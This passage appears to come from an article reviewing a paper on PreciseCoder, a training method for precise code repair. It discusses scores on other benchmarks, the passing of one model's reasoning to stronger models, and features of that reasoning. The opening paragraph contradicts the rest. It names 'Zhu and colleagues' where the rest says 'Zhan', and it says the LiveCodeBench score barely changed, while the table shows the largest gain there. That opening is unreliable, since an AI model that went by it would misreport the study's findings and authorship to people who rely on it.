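Training the 4B model to make small repairs with Zhu and colleagues' edit penalty left its score on LiveCodeBench, which tests other programming tasks, almost unchanged, whereas imitation and preference training lowered it. When Zhu and colleagues trained only a small add-on to the weights, the score changed by between −2.2 and +0.1 points, depending on the add-on's size.

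Zhan and colleagues tested their models on five other benchmarks. The first three involve writing code from a description. CruxEval asks what a short function does with a given input, or which input would produce a given output, and DebugBench is a repair benchmark. Each cell gives the score before training, after pass/fail training and after PreciseCoder:

| Benchmark | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 43.2% / 44.2% / 46.5% | 45.7% / 48.4% / 47.6% |
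| LiveCodeBench | 42.4% / 49.8% / 53.3% | 45.2% / 52.6% / 57.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 86.6% / 86.6% / 92.1% | 90.2% / 92.7% / 91.7% |
| CruxEval | 85.9% / 64.6% / 90.5% | 89.2% / 91.6% / 90.7% |
| DebugBench | 67.0% / 75.5% / 72.9% | 75.3% / 78.6% / 77.1% |

PreciseCoder improved every score. LiveCodeBench scores improved the most, perhaps because many of the training programs came from other problems in the same collection.

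The only severe loss was on CruxEval, where the 4B model trained with pass/fail rewards fell 21 points. The same model held steady or improved on the other four benchmarks, and the 9B model improved on CruxEval after the same kind of training. A general loss of skill should have shown up on the other benchmarks too, so the cause may be narrower, such as how the model finishes or formats its answers on CruxEval. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the drop.

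DebugBench is the only repair test in the table, so it deserves more discussion than Zhan and colleagues give it. Pass/fail training beat PreciseCoder on this benchmark at both model sizes, by 2.6 and 1.5 points. PreciseCoder may therefore fix slightly fewer unfamiliar bugs in exchange for smaller edits, although the paper reports only pass rates for DebugBench, not edit sizes.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

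The models in these experiments write out their reasoning before they answer. Zhan and colleagues tested whether that text alone could make another model edit more precisely. They had the 9B PreciseCoder model reason about a buggy program for up to 4,096 tokens, then placed the text at the start of the other model's reasoning, as if that model had written it.

They first gave the trained model's written reasoning to the original 9B model and had it write the repair without any reasoning of its own. Its pass rate rose from 41.2% to 58.3% and its precision from 43.9% to 58.4%. These gains are 73% and 60%, respectively, of those training produced. Most of what training changed is therefore present in the written reasoning, and the untrained model can use it.

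Next, they gave the text to five stronger models, which could continue reasoning before they answered. The interfaces of Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol don't allow anyone to write the start of the model's reasoning, so for those two the text went into the prompt:

| Model receiving the text | Pass rate | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.8% → 78.1% | 51.0% → 62.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 75.3% → 75.9% | 55.3% → 60.9% |
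| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 76.1% → 74.6% | 57.8% → 63.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 83.0% → 82.3% | 56.2% → 68.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% → 87.3% | 61.5% → 66.1% |

Precision rose by 4.6 to 12.4 points, and most of the pass rates changed little. It is surprising that a 9B model could help GPT-5.6 Sol, since its own pass rate on these tasks is about 22 points lower.

The gains don't depend on PreciseCoder's particular reward, though. In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B the reasoning of their other 9B models too:

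| Source of the text | That model's own precision | Qwen3.6-27B's pass rate | Qwen3.6-27B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | n/a | 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Original 9B model | 43.9% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Pass/fail training | 41.7% | 74.2% | 58.4% |
| EA-GRPO | 67.0% | 76.1% | 62.1% |
| PreciseCoder, average of three runs | 67.7% | 76.6% | 61.1% |

EA-GRPO's reasoning worked as well as PreciseCoder's. Even the pass/fail model's reasoning raised precision by 7.4 points, about three-quarters of the average gain from PreciseCoder's. It helped far more than the original 9B model's reasoning, although the pass/fail model was slightly less precise than the original. This does not fit Zhan and colleagues' claim that the benefit grows with how precisely the model that wrote the reasoning was trained to edit.

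A better explanation may be that the text helps the stronger model find the bug. The pass/fail model was good at finding bugs, as its recall showed, even though it also changed other lines. A model that receives its reasoning can use the diagnosis without copying the edit. The smaller additional gain from the EA-GRPO and PreciseCoder texts might then come from their more limited edits. Zhan and colleagues tested all these sources with only one stronger model, Qwen3.6-27B, so we don't know whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have benefited as much from the pass/fail model's reasoning.

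Giving Qwen3.6-27B PreciseCoder's reasoning text reduced the size of its edits much less than training did. The model edited 6.7 lines on average without the text, 5.7 with it, and 2.6 after its own PreciseCoder training.

### What changed in the reasoning

To find out what the text contains, Zhan and colleagues counted words and phrases in the models' reasoning about the held-out programs. These are some of their results for the 9B models, with rates per 1,000 words:

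| Feature of the reasoning | Original | Pass/fail | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs where it quotes every buggy line | 43% | 78% | 71% |
| Expressions of doubt, such as "might be" | 5.4 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| Repeats of the instructions | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Remarks that the prompt says there is a bug | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

Both kinds of training made the model reason for longer and quote more code, but only PreciseCoder made it much more tentative. With PreciseCoder, the model also almost stopped arguing that a bug must exist because it had been told so in the prompt. Its reasoning typically included phrases such as "is valid" and "keep the", which Zhan and colleagues interpret as the model considering whether to keep each line.

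The results from the 4B models don't fully support that account. At that size, the PreciseCoder model repeated the instructions more than three times as often as the pass/fail model, the opposite of the pattern at 9B. Its expressions of doubt increased only slightly. The drop in remarks that the prompt says there is a bug did occur at both sizes.

In all eight models that Zhan and colleagues examined, including two large models from other developers, recall was 4 to 19 points higher on programs where the reasoning quoted every buggy line. But a bug that is easy to spot is also easier to quote and repair, so the quoting may not be what improves recall. Quoting also can't explain why PreciseCoder edits more precisely than the pass/fail model at 9B, because the pass/fail model quoted the buggy lines more often at that size.

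Zhan and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects. They hypothesize that the stronger models benefit from the line that the text names and from its verdict on each edit. One way to test this would be to delete either the quoted lines or the verdicts before passing the text on, and see which deletion removes the gain in precision.
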